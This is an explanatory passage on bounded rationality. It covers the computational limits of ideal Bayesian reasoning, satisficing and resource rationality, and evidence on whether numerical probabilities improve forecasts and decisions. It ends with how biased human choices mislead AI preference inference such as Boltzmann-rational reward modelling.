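Choosing between options can be as hard as working out probabilities. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, imagine a shopper choosing among ten goods. She could buy any of 1,024 combinations, so complete preferences would cover 523,776 pairs of combinations. A typical American supermarket sells more than 40,000 different items.

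If the value of a basket is just the sum of the values of its items, she can rank all 1,024 baskets using ten numbers, without considering each pair separately. But she also has a budget, and finding the best basket she can afford is a version of the *knapsack problem*, which is also NP-hard.

An economist might say that the shopper only acts *as if* she had solved this problem. Bossaerts and colleagues call this a false defence, because someone who always picks the best basket has solved the problem, however she did it. They are right about a shopper who never fails, but an as-if model only has to be roughly right about the choices people usually make, so it can still hold if she sometimes picks the second-best basket.

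An ideal Bayesian agent must also be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each player can force a draw. Two ideal agents would know which of these is true. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that if they cared only about the result, either one would resign before the first move or they would agree to a draw.

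Even avoiding contradictions is beyond us. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered someone checking 140 logically independent beliefs for contradictions by going through every combination of true and false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to finish.

Logical omniscience also rules out some sensible opinions. Someone who hasn't looked up the millionth digit of pi might reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, so an ideal agent has a credence of 1 in the right digit and 0 in the rest. Bayesian theory has a rule for learning from draws from an urn, but none for what to believe halfway through a calculation. Bossaerts and colleagues make a related point about a shopper who doesn't know which basket is best. She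 could try baskets at random and update her opinion each time, but a more systematic search will often find the best one sooner.

### Good enough

In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed a different standard. An ideal agent looking for a flat would list every available flat, work out the value of each and the probability of getting it, and choose the one with the highest expected utility. Simon's flat-hunter decides what would be good enough and takes the first flat that qualifies. Simon called this *satisficing*. On a common reading, he thought it was what rationality requires of people with limited time and information, rather than a second-best option.

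Satisficing means taking the first option that meets a threshold, so the quality of the choice depends on where the threshold is set. If it is too low, a flat-hunter will take a damp basement if that is the first flat she sees. Working out the right threshold may be as hard as the original problem.

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues looked for rules that work well in particular environments, such as *take-the-best*. Someone using this rule to compare the sizes of two German cities, as in the third section, goes through the clues she knows, starting with the most reliable. She stops at the first clue that favours one city and picks that city. When Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule in computer simulations in 1996, it did about as well as methods that combined all the clues.

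*Resource rationality* is an attempt to explain when such shortcuts are the right ones. For Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, the best way of making a decision is the one, among those a person's brain can carry out, that gives the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and effort spent thinking.

Satisficing is the best method for some problems in which examining each further option takes effort. Lieder and Griffiths argue that a person never has to solve the formula herself, because evolution and experience have mostly equipped her with good methods already. If she did have to solve it, she would need to work out how much to think before she could start thinking, which could make her task harder.

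A method that makes more mistakes can still do better overall. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, give a formula for the accuracy of someone who imagines a few cases and goes with the majority. Suppose a second-hand bookseller is deciding which books to keep and which to throw out. She gains £1 for each right decision and loses £1 for each wrong one. Some books are obvious and some are toss-ups, so the probability that the better option is right is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%. She takes five seconds to put each book in its place, plus one second for each customer she imagines picking it up.

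| Customers imagined | Right | Average gain per book | Books per hour | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | £0.00 | 720 | £0 |
| 1 | 67% | £0.33 | 600 | £200 |
| 3 | 70% | £0.40 | 450 | £180 |
| 5 | 71% | £0.43 | 360 | £154 |

If she used her full credences, she would be right 75% of the time. Imagining one customer gets her two thirds of the way from random guessing to that accuracy, and after that she does better to move on to the next book. The best number of customers to imagine depends on how long each task takes and how much mistakes matter. If putting each book away took a minute, she should imagine seven. If mistakes didn't matter and imagining a customer took as long as putting a book away, she should guess at random.

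Vul and colleagues conclude that people who rely on one or two samples may be making good use of their time. They assume that people can draw samples from the right distribution without much effort, but Kwisthout and colleagues say this ability needs explaining. The argument also applies best to a long run of small decisions, since someone deciding whether to have an operation can't make up for a mistake by deciding quickly about something else.

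The theory can fail a test if researchers decide in advance how much weight to give the time and effort of thinking. When people earn points for quickly judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they tend to spend longer looking than would earn them the most points. But Lieder and Griffiths also recommend revising the assumed limits of the mind when predictions fail. Bowers and Davis's complaint about Bayesian theories, that researchers can adjust the assumptions until the behaviour looks ideal, could therefore still apply. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present the approach as a way to find explanations, not as a new standard for judging people.

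Icard treats the Bayesian ideal as a standard. If "ought" implies "can", nobody ought to have coherent credences about everything, and a useful theory of rationality should identify the best an agent can do given its particular limits. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee (1985) denied that "ought" implies "can" for beliefs. For example, a mother may be psychologically unable to believe that her son committed a crime, but her evidence still supports that belief.

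Both sides can be right. The ideal may be a good account of what the evidence supports, and resource rationality may be a good account of how long the bookseller should spend on each book.

### Small worlds

A limited reasoner can also use ordinary probabilities on a much smaller problem. Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people must have plain beliefs instead of credences, because updating a large body of credences would be too complicated. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, replies that plain beliefs don't help. Chess, for example, involves no chance, but nobody can work through the whole game. Anyone who reasons, with or without probabilities, has to ignore almost everything.

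Savage saw this problem when he presented his theory. Taken literally, it would require a person to choose one plan for her whole life, covering every possible turn of events, and he called that "utterly ridiculous". He thought even planning a picnic this way was beyond us. He suggested that people instead apply the theory to a *small world*, a simplified problem with only a few possibilities. The table for the walker and her umbrella in the first section described a small world. It left out the chance that the umbrella would break or that lightning would strike her.

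Greco describes thinking as a two-stage process in which a person first picks a small world and then reasons about it using probabilities, exactly or approximately. A small world of ten yes-or-no claims has only 1,024 combinations, so the second stage can be manageable. Kwisthout and colleagues asked for this kind of restriction, although they would also want to know how large a small world can get before the calculation becomes too hard.

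Ignoring a possibility amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and many Bayesians think that is a mistake. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a credence of zero. A poker player who leaves cheating out of her small world will never come to suspect it by updating, however strange the cards. She could reserve 1% for "something else", but she would have no idea how likely any particular evidence would be if that were true, or how she should act. Greco thinks she should instead be ready to abandon her small world and build another that includes cheating.

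This seems a fair description of what careful people do, but it leaves a large part of rationality outside the theory. A person could reason perfectly about the wrong small world and make a terrible decision. Savage admitted that he could not say how to choose a small world, and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience. Greco admits that philosophers still have no good account of how to choose one.

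### Is closer better?

Getting closer to the ideal might be worthwhile even though nobody reaches it. Julia Staffel defends this idea in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), using results she proved with Glauber De Bona. The arguments in the second section show that full coherence protects people from sure losses and needlessly inaccurate credences. Staffel argues that someone who becomes less incoherent in the right way gains some of these benefits without being fully coherent.

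The person in the second section who has a credence of 0.6 in both A and not-A is an easy case. In the table, she buys a £10 ticket on each claim at her own prices. The last column gives her Brier penalty, which is the same whether or not A is true.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Sure loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | £2 | 0.26 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | £1 | 0.2525 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.25 |

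Going halfway halves her loss and gives her most of the gain in accuracy. But she can also become less incoherent and less accurate at the same time. If she lowers only her credence in not-A, to 0.5, her sure loss again falls to £1, but her penalty rises to 0.305 if A is false.

People can easily see which way to adjust their credences in two claims. But even checking whether credences in a large set of related claims are coherent is NP-hard, so a person may know that their credences could be improved without knowing which change would improve them.

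A more general difficulty is that if a person breaks several rules of rationality, obeying one more of them may leave her further from the truth. Philosophers call this the *problem of the second best*. The idea comes from economics, where Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

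Errors that cancel out are the simplest example. In the breast cancer problem from the first section, a positive test should raise the probability of cancer from 1% to about 9%. Suppose a doctor makes both of the mistakes that psychologists have found. She ignores how rare the disease is and starts from even odds, and she gives the test too little weight, multiplying the odds by 1.5 instead of ten. She concludes that the probability is 60%. A colleague then teaches her to weigh test results properly but doesn't mention base rates. She now multiplies even odds by ten and gets 91%, so correcting one mistake has made her answer much worse.

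This example doesn't contradict Staffel's result, which concerns coherence, because the doctor's credences are coherent both times. She has 0.6 in cancer and 0.4 in no cancer, then 0.91 and 0.09. But the example also shows how little the result covers. A person who wants to reason better usually has to decide which habit to change, and knowing what an ideal agent would do doesn't tell her which single change would help.

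Greco doubts that the ideal is relevant to us at all if Harman is right that people don't have credences. Advice on improving credences would be useless to someone who has none. But people do seem to have rough degrees of confidence, so the advice should be of some use to most of us.

### A lookup table and a literal-minded pupil

The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised the ideal more directly in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. He argues against the view that the ideal Bayesian agent defines perfect rationality and that we should understand ordinary reasoners in terms of it. He does not object to Bayesian methods in statistics.

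Ngo starts with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists only of an enormous lookup table. In Ngo's version, the table lists the best action for every series of inputs that could arrive in the next million years. The machine would behave like a perfect reasoner for all that time, but nobody would study it to learn how thinking works, because it does no thinking.

Ngo argues that the ideal Bayesian is similar. Take a *Solomonoff inductor*, an imaginary reasoner whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. To weigh a piece of evidence, it has to run every program, and so simulate every universe a program could describe, up to the moment the evidence appears. Ngo says this is a different kind of activity from reasoning, and that it would be a mistake to expect lessons about thinking from it just because the two would agree given unlimited thinking time.

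One reader answered sarcastically that scientists should then give up much of their mathematics. Thermodynamics, for example, describes what happens with infinitely many particles, but engineers use it for real gases. Ngo replied that he knew of no general rule for telling useful idealisations from useless ones, but that without evidence that an idealisation works, people can easily overrate it because they can prove theorems about it. His reply is reasonable, but his comparison with Blockhead has a weakness, because somebody had to decide which actions were best before filling in the table. The standard they used might still be the right one for judging the results of thinking, even though the table doesn't show anyone how to think.

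In the dialogue that forms the second half of the essay, Bob tells Alice that she will reason better if she tries to be more like an ideal Bayesian, and Alice takes him literally. An ideal agent has already drawn every conclusion from its old evidence, so she asks whether she should stop reconsidering hers. She also asks whether she should think of as many far-fetched hypotheses as possible, such as that an evil demon is deceiving her, and whether she should work out her credences to more decimal places. An ideal agent is certain of having received the evidence it updates on, so she asks whether she should be certain too. She also asks whether she should stop making predictions, since an ideal agent gains nothing by predicting a result in advance. It can judge afterwards, without bias, how strongly each theory implied the result.

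Bob tells Alice each time not to be silly. He says people haven't drawn every conclusion from their evidence, don't have time to consider hypotheses about demons, and need to predict in advance because otherwise they will persuade themselves that their favourite theory implied whatever happened. When Alice asks what is left, he recommends treating beliefs as probabilities, starting from base rates and changing one's mind when new evidence arrives. Alice objects that people who aren't Bayesians accept most of this too. Ngo agrees with her. He thinks such advice is useful, but that each piece should "stand or fall on its own", without relying on theorems about an ideal agent for authority.

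Several of Bob's answers are less arbitrary than they look. According to resource rationality, Alice should ignore the demon and not add decimal places because thinking about either takes time and almost never changes what she should do. Limited memory and bias explain why she should make predictions. Bob's common sense therefore has a principle behind it, but applying that principle requires knowing a good deal about human minds, which the theory of the ideal agent doesn't cover.

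The best-known reply to Ngo, apart from those about designing AI, compares the ideal to a perfect heat engine. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out a limit on how much heat any engine can turn into work. An engine that draws its heat at 600 kelvin and releases the rest at 300 can turn at most half of it into work. Nobody can build a perfect engine, and, as the reader who made the comparison put it, you can't improve your car by writing thermodynamic equations on the engine casing. But a good engine designer should know about the limit. Similarly, someone who understands the ideal reasoner can take rules of thumb from it, such as preferring simpler hypotheses.

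The comparison works well where we can calculate the limit. The bookseller could be right at most 75% of the time, so we can tell how much she loses by imagining only one customer, and we can tell that the doctor's 91% is wrong. But an engineer can calculate Carnot's limit for any engine from two temperatures, while no such formula gives the ideal credence that a woman's brother will move abroad. On questions like that, people can't measure how far they fall short of the ideal, or even agree on what it would be.

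Another reader gave an example from work, where a large company's spelling and grammar checker multiplied a prior by the strength of the evidence. The code was so scattered that nobody there knew this any more. The reader recognised the formula and noticed that two numbers in it differed for no good reason. It turned out that the programmers had tested the system partly on the same data they had used to adjust it, and correcting this improved its performance. Knowing the ideal form of the calculation helped the reader find the fault, although a careful programmer might have found the overlapping data without it.

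A third reader said that few people naturally ask how likely a hypothesis was beforehand and how strongly it implied the evidence, and that Bayes' rule is the best way to teach them to. Ngo answered that long before anyone wrote down the formula, people were asking what they used to believe and what they had learned, and that making the advice more precise also makes it harder to apply. Neither offered evidence on whether learning to think in explicit probabilities improves people's judgements.

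## Do people decide better when they write down explicit numbers?

There is some evidence on whether explicit probabilities improve people's judgement, largely because governments want to know how likely events are and their advisers have usually answered in words rather than numbers.

### How likely is "likely"?

In March 1951, an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official asked what odds he and his colleagues had meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant. One had meant 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest were in between.

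In 1961, America's military chiefs privately gave a group of Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good, and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

Kent wanted analysts to use a short list of phrases with fixed meanings, such as "probable" for 75%, give or take 12 points. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision, and he stopped trying to get everyone to agree on a vocabulary. In a CIA survey, the most common answer for "unlikely" was 20%, and about 80% of analysts answered within ten points of that. For "serious possibility", only 49% answered within ten points of the most common answer.

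The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, has an official list of the probabilities its phrases stand for. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a study in which 223 people read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities intended. Some readers saw only the phrase, with or without access to the list, and others saw a range of numbers beside the phrase. The table gives the median answers.

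| Phrase | Official meaning | Phrase alone | Phrase with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the official list helped only a little. Putting numbers in the sentence itself helped more, but 41% of answers still fell outside the official range, compared with 53% without the numbers. The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the trouble with "unlikely" and "very unlikely", since three of the six described how unlikely it was that something had *not* happened or would *not* happen.

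The problem also occurs in other languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports that changing the definitions to match how people already use the words raised the share of readers' answers that fit the definitions from 26% to only around 40%.

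Words for probability can also suggest how much experts agree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. Readers assumed scientists agreed less about an outcome when it was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

### Forecasting tournaments

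Numbers are clearer than words, but they may not be more accurate. In 2011, an American intelligence research agency began a series of tournaments in which volunteers gave numerical probabilities for political and economic events, such as North Korea testing a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The organisers graded the forecasts using the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

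The project assigned some forecasters at random to a course of less than an hour on base rates, common biases and similar topics. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the course improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. Working in teams also helped. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that the more accurate forecasters tended to spend longer on each question and to update their forecasts more often.

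*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project also put its best forecasters in elite teams and improved how it combined forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the combined forecast further from 50%. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each learns a different fact that moves her to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all three facts would have odds of (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93%. If all three had read the same newspaper article, 70% would have been right, so the size of the adjustment depends on how much information people share.

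These results show how to improve numerical forecasts, but not that numbers are better than words, because everyone in the tournament used numbers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested that comparison indirectly by rounding 888,328 of the project's forecasts, as if the forecasters had been limited to a few phrases. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

| | Seven phrases (official US list) | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
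|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| The best 2% ("superforecasters") | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

For most people, then, seven well-chosen phrases would have been almost as good as a percentage. The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their scores were already so good. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to something that doesn't happen, her penalty is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 7% raises the penalty to 0.0049, which is about twelve times as large but still tiny.

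However, Friedman and colleagues assumed that readers take a phrase to mean the middle of its official range. The IPCC studies suggest that many don't, so words probably lose more in practice than this table implies. Friedman and colleagues also found that training and teamwork predicted who benefited from precision, but being good at maths or highly educated didn't once they allowed for overall accuracy.

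### Numbers can make forecasts worse

People who haven't practised may do worse with numbers. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave 35 questions about world affairs to national security officials and members of the public. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. To compare the answers fairly, the researchers sorted the percentages into seven categories matching the phrases. Brier scores were worse for those who used numbers, by 14% among officials and 11% among the public. Another way of interpreting the phrases reduced these gaps to 6% and 4%.

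The people who used numbers gave extreme answers more often. Someone who is fairly sure of a claim may start at 100% and come down to 95%, but if she has to use a phrase, she may settle for "very likely", which is weaker. Most of the difference came from the less accurate half of the participants, and the more accurate half showed no significant difference.

But people are still overconfident when they use phrases instead of numbers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Claims they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and claims they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time.

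Before the survey, a random group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been badly overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), and nearly all the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. Even so, they did worse on average than if they had answered 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25.

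### From forecasts to decisions

A more accurate forecast improves a decision only if it changes what the person does. Suppose a homeowner can spend £100 on a repair that would prevent £5,000 of flood damage. If she cares only about the average cost, the repair is worth making when the chance of a flood is above 2%. "Very unlikely" could mean 1%, which wouldn't justify the repair, or 7%, which would.

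There is much less evidence about decisions than about forecasts. We can compare a forecast with what happened, but we can rarely find out what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also studied decisions by asking officials about imaginary missions, such as a raid to free hostages. One version said it was "likely" that the hostages were in a certain building and "very likely" that soldiers could then get them out alive. Another gave the chances as 65% and 80%. In a group of 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.3 out of 7 with words and 4.5 with numbers. Support for waiting for more information was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. A separate group of 208 officials, who read about three different missions, showed no clear overall change in support for acting.

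One possible explanation is that readers can multiply numbers. The raid has only a 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% chance of success, which is easy to miss when its two stages are described as "likely" and "very likely". Friedman and colleagues showed that numbers can change decisions, but they didn't test this explanation. Because the missions were imaginary, nobody can say whether the more cautious officials chose better.

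### Breaking a judgement into parts

Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with difficult choices, often divide a hard question into easier ones. To estimate how many driving tests people take in Britain each year, for example, you could estimate how many people start learning, what share of them take a test and how many attempts they need, then multiply. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong (1994) tested this method on ten problems with 280 people. It improved estimates of very large quantities that people knew little about, but often worsened estimates of more familiar quantities. Each part has its own error, and multiplying the parts can compound these errors.

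Organisations that need numbers from experts often follow a fixed procedure. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, the experts first read the same summary of the evidence. Each then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, followed by a middle value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. Starting with the extremes should make people less likely to stay too close to a single guess. The experts then compare and discuss their answers, and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them.

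Roger Cooke's method for combining experts' estimates weights each expert by their results on test questions. Along with the real questions, the experts answer about ten whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, they give a middle value and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges miss the true value six times out of ten gets little or no weight in the final answer. Experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow get the most weight.

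Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies that had used this method. They set the experts' weights using most of the test questions and checked the results on the others. On a measure combining the reliability and narrowness of the ranges, the weighted answers scored better than a simple average of the experts in 26 studies. They scored better because their ranges were narrower, although the ranges were also somewhat less reliable. This is fairly good evidence for the method, but it comes partly from the method's inventor and concerns the test questions rather than the ones the experts had met to answer. SHELF is harder to evaluate because its experts usually judge only things nobody knows yet.

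### What numbers leave out

Many intelligence officers object that numbers make guesses look like measurements. In a widely used textbook, Mark Lowenthal asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, other than in the strength of the analyst's conviction. A Bayesian would answer that the number is meant to express that strength of conviction. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) discuss a deeper objection, that it makes no sense to give a probability to a unique event. They note that every event is unique in some way, and the tournaments show that people can forecast such events with some success. False precision is a real danger, but the officials who read numbers about the hostage raid became more interested in further information, which isn't what we would expect if the numbers had made the guesses look like established facts.

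There is better evidence that numbers draw attention away from whatever isn't quantified. The lawyer Laurence Tribe warned in 1971 that numerical evidence in a trial could overshadow other evidence. In experiments by Linda Chang, Erika Kirgios and two colleagues (2024), people chose, for example, between an employee who was more likely to advance and one who was more likely to stay. They tended to favour whichever employee was better on the quality described in numbers. Putting numbers on only part of a decision can therefore bias it, even if every number is correct.

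A third problem arises when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Suppose three charities would each prevent 100 illnesses with the same donation. An analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be 80 or 120, so her estimates are right on average. But the chance that at least one of them is 120 is 7/8, so her *highest* estimate will average

7/8 × 120 + 1/8 × 80 = 115.

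With ten charities it will average almost 120. The charity that comes top is likely to be one she has overestimated, an effect James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) called the *optimizer's curse*.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a related warning in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). He argued that an estimate is only evidence about how good a charity is, and that we should combine it with a prior based on how good such charities usually are. Suppose charities of a certain kind prevent 50 illnesses on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, we should move from 50 toward the estimate by only a fraction of the gap, 20² / (20² + *e*²), where *e* is the standard deviation of the estimate's error.

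| | Careful study | Rough guess |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 100 | 150 |
| Standard deviation of error | 10 | 40 |
| Fraction of the gap to keep | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Adjusted estimate | 90 | 70 |

The charity with the rough estimate looked much better but turns out worse. Someone who took both estimates literally would tend to choose the charities she knew least about. A person who picks whichever charity *feels* best makes the same mistake and has no formula to correct it, so this isn't a reason to avoid numbers. But the formula works well only if its user has a good idea of how wrong her estimates tend to be.

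### The Bayesian mindset

Ten years later, Karnofsky called himself an enthusiast for what he calls the *Bayesian mindset*, making decisions by writing down rough probabilities and values and seeing what they imply. He presents it as a promising experiment and accepts that it is far from the theory of the ideal agent. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that he also co-founded, had already taken up part of the idea. Its *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments* describes plans for a calibration game to train staff.

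Karnofsky hopes that writing down numbers will also make disagreements clearer. If two friends of the woman with the job offers disagree about which she should take, they might write down their numbers and find that they agree about how likely each job is to last but disagree about how much that matters.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that numbers can also hide what people disagree about. The critic imagines joining a poker game without knowing the rules, or even what a card game is. An experienced player can usefully estimate the probability that an opponent has a pair of aces, but the newcomer should ask how the game works before estimating any probabilities. Likewise, two people who give different probabilities may understand the situation differently, and arguing over the numbers could distract them from that.

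This is Greco's problem of choosing a small world, from the last section. The critic illustrates it with an example from the researcher Nate Soares, in which you have strong evidence that Mars is in the east and almost equally strong evidence that it is in the west. It would be better to consider whether Mars moves than to weigh the evidence and conclude that it is slightly more likely to be in the east.

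Numbers sometimes reveal that kind of confusion. In Friedman's survey, some officials estimated how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average answers added up to 110%, though the two probabilities can't total more than 100%. If both sets of officials had said "quite likely", nobody would have noticed the inconsistency. But an inconsistency only shows that something is wrong, and people could remove it by adjusting their numbers without learning anything about Boko Haram or ISIS.

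The critic accepts explicit probabilities where forecasters have a good record and there is reason to think the future will work the same way. That covers many questions like those in the tournaments, where people forecast an average of 76 days before the question closed. It doesn't obviously cover events decades away. The case of the woman who can't decide whether her brother is 60% or 75% likely to move abroad is somewhere in between. She knows him well, but she has probably never kept a record of such predictions, and she would learn more by asking him whether he has applied for a visa than by trying to settle on a number.

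## What goes wrong when a machine assumes people maximise expected utility?

Hardly anyone writes down their utilities, so a machine meant to help people usually has to work out what they want from what they choose. To do this, it needs a model of how people's wants lead to their choices. If people always took the option with the highest expected utility, a single choice would reveal a lot. But the same person chooses differently on different days, so AI researchers usually assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they tend to pick the better option and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large.

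### From choices to utilities

The usual formula makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the option),

where β is a number for how reliably the person picks the better option. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this the most common model of its kind in AI. Researchers know it as *Boltzmann rationality*, after a similar formula in physics.

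Suppose that walking home from work has a utility of 1 for a woman and taking the bus has a utility of 0. If β is 1, the chance that she walks on a given evening is

exp(1) / [exp(1) + exp(0)] = 2.72 / 3.72,

or 73%. If β is 3, the chance is 95%, and if β is 0 she might as well toss a coin. A machine can run the calculation backwards. If she walks on 73% of evenings, the odds are 2.72 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, so β times the difference in utility must be 1.

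*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies this idea to long sequences of actions. A programmer who can't write down everything that makes for good driving can instead record a good driver and have a computer search for rewards that would make the driver's behaviour likely. Companies also use the formula to train language models. They ask people which of two answers is better, over many pairs, then fit a score to each answer so that the formula predicts the comparisons. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, its score should be about 1.39 higher, the natural logarithm of 4. The company then trains the model to give answers with high scores.

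### A short-sighted commuter

The formula allows for random mistakes, but many of the errors described in earlier sections were systematic. Suppose walking reduces the woman's comfort by 2 units now and brings health benefits worth 3 units later, so it is worth 1 overall. When she leaves work, she counts later benefits at only half their value. Walking then seems worth 3/2 − 2 = −0.5, and with β at 1 she walks on only 38% of evenings.

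A machine observes these choices and is given β and the amount of comfort she gives up by walking. Its inference depends on how much it assumes she discounts the later benefits.

| Weight the machine thinks she gives to later benefits | Inferred health benefit | Inferred value of walking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (noisily rational) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% (correct) | 3 | 1 |

The machine in the first row orders her a taxi every evening, which we assume is worth the same to her as the bus. She now gets 0 per evening, less than the 0.38 she averaged when she chose for herself. More data would make things worse. If she walks on 38 evenings out of 100, those choices favour a value of −0.5 over the true value of 1 by nearly 500 billion to one. The machine in the second row has the strength of her bias wrong but still gives her good advice.

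Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same pattern with simulated people. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true utilities, so the machine's answer could not be checked against them. Treating a biased person as noisily rational was sometimes worse than learning nothing from her choices. A machine that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

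Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make choices more informative if the machine models it correctly. A perfectly rational commuter would walk every evening whether the health benefits were worth 3 or 30, so the machine could learn only that they were worth more than 2. A commuter who makes random mistakes walks more often as the benefits increase, so the machine can estimate their size from how often she walks. In one of the driving examples, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't. In the simulations, every type of bias except one based on prospect theory made choices more informative than perfect rationality did, at some strength of the bias.

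This is encouraging only if the machine can find out which biases people have.

### The same behaviour, opposite wants

The short-sighted commuter behaves exactly like someone who values her health at 1.5 and makes no systematic mistake. Watching her plan next month's journeys would not settle which description is right. If she plans to walk, her evening choices may be the mistake, or she may have planned wrongly because she likes to think of herself as a walker.

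Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They split an explanation of behaviour into what a person wants and how she chooses actions based on those wants. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some way of choosing would produce that behaviour from those wants. Here are four explanations of why a woman always takes the bus.

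| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Comfort and good health | Gives too little weight to later benefits |
| To take the bus | Does what she most wants |
| Nothing | Takes the bus whatever she wants |
| Not to take the bus | Does what she least wants |

All four fit her behaviour perfectly, and would still fit if the machine knew what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do in such cases, doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that could express an explanation. Any explanation has to include enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and "she wants to do whatever she does" adds almost nothing to that. Reversing both her wants and her way of choosing adds only a couple of minus signs, so an explanation in which she hates everything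 she seems to like is about as simple as the original.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. They don't prove this, and their other results depend on using a reasonable programming language. But even if the sensible explanation were fairly simple, its reversed version would be about as simple.

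People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't come from observation alone. A programmer could give a machine some of these assumptions, for example that people rarely aim at the opposite of what they want, or that a considered plan is a better guide to what someone wants than an impulse. Such assumptions will sometimes be controversial. For example, Savage thought that certain choices between lottery tickets were mistakes, and Allais disagreed.

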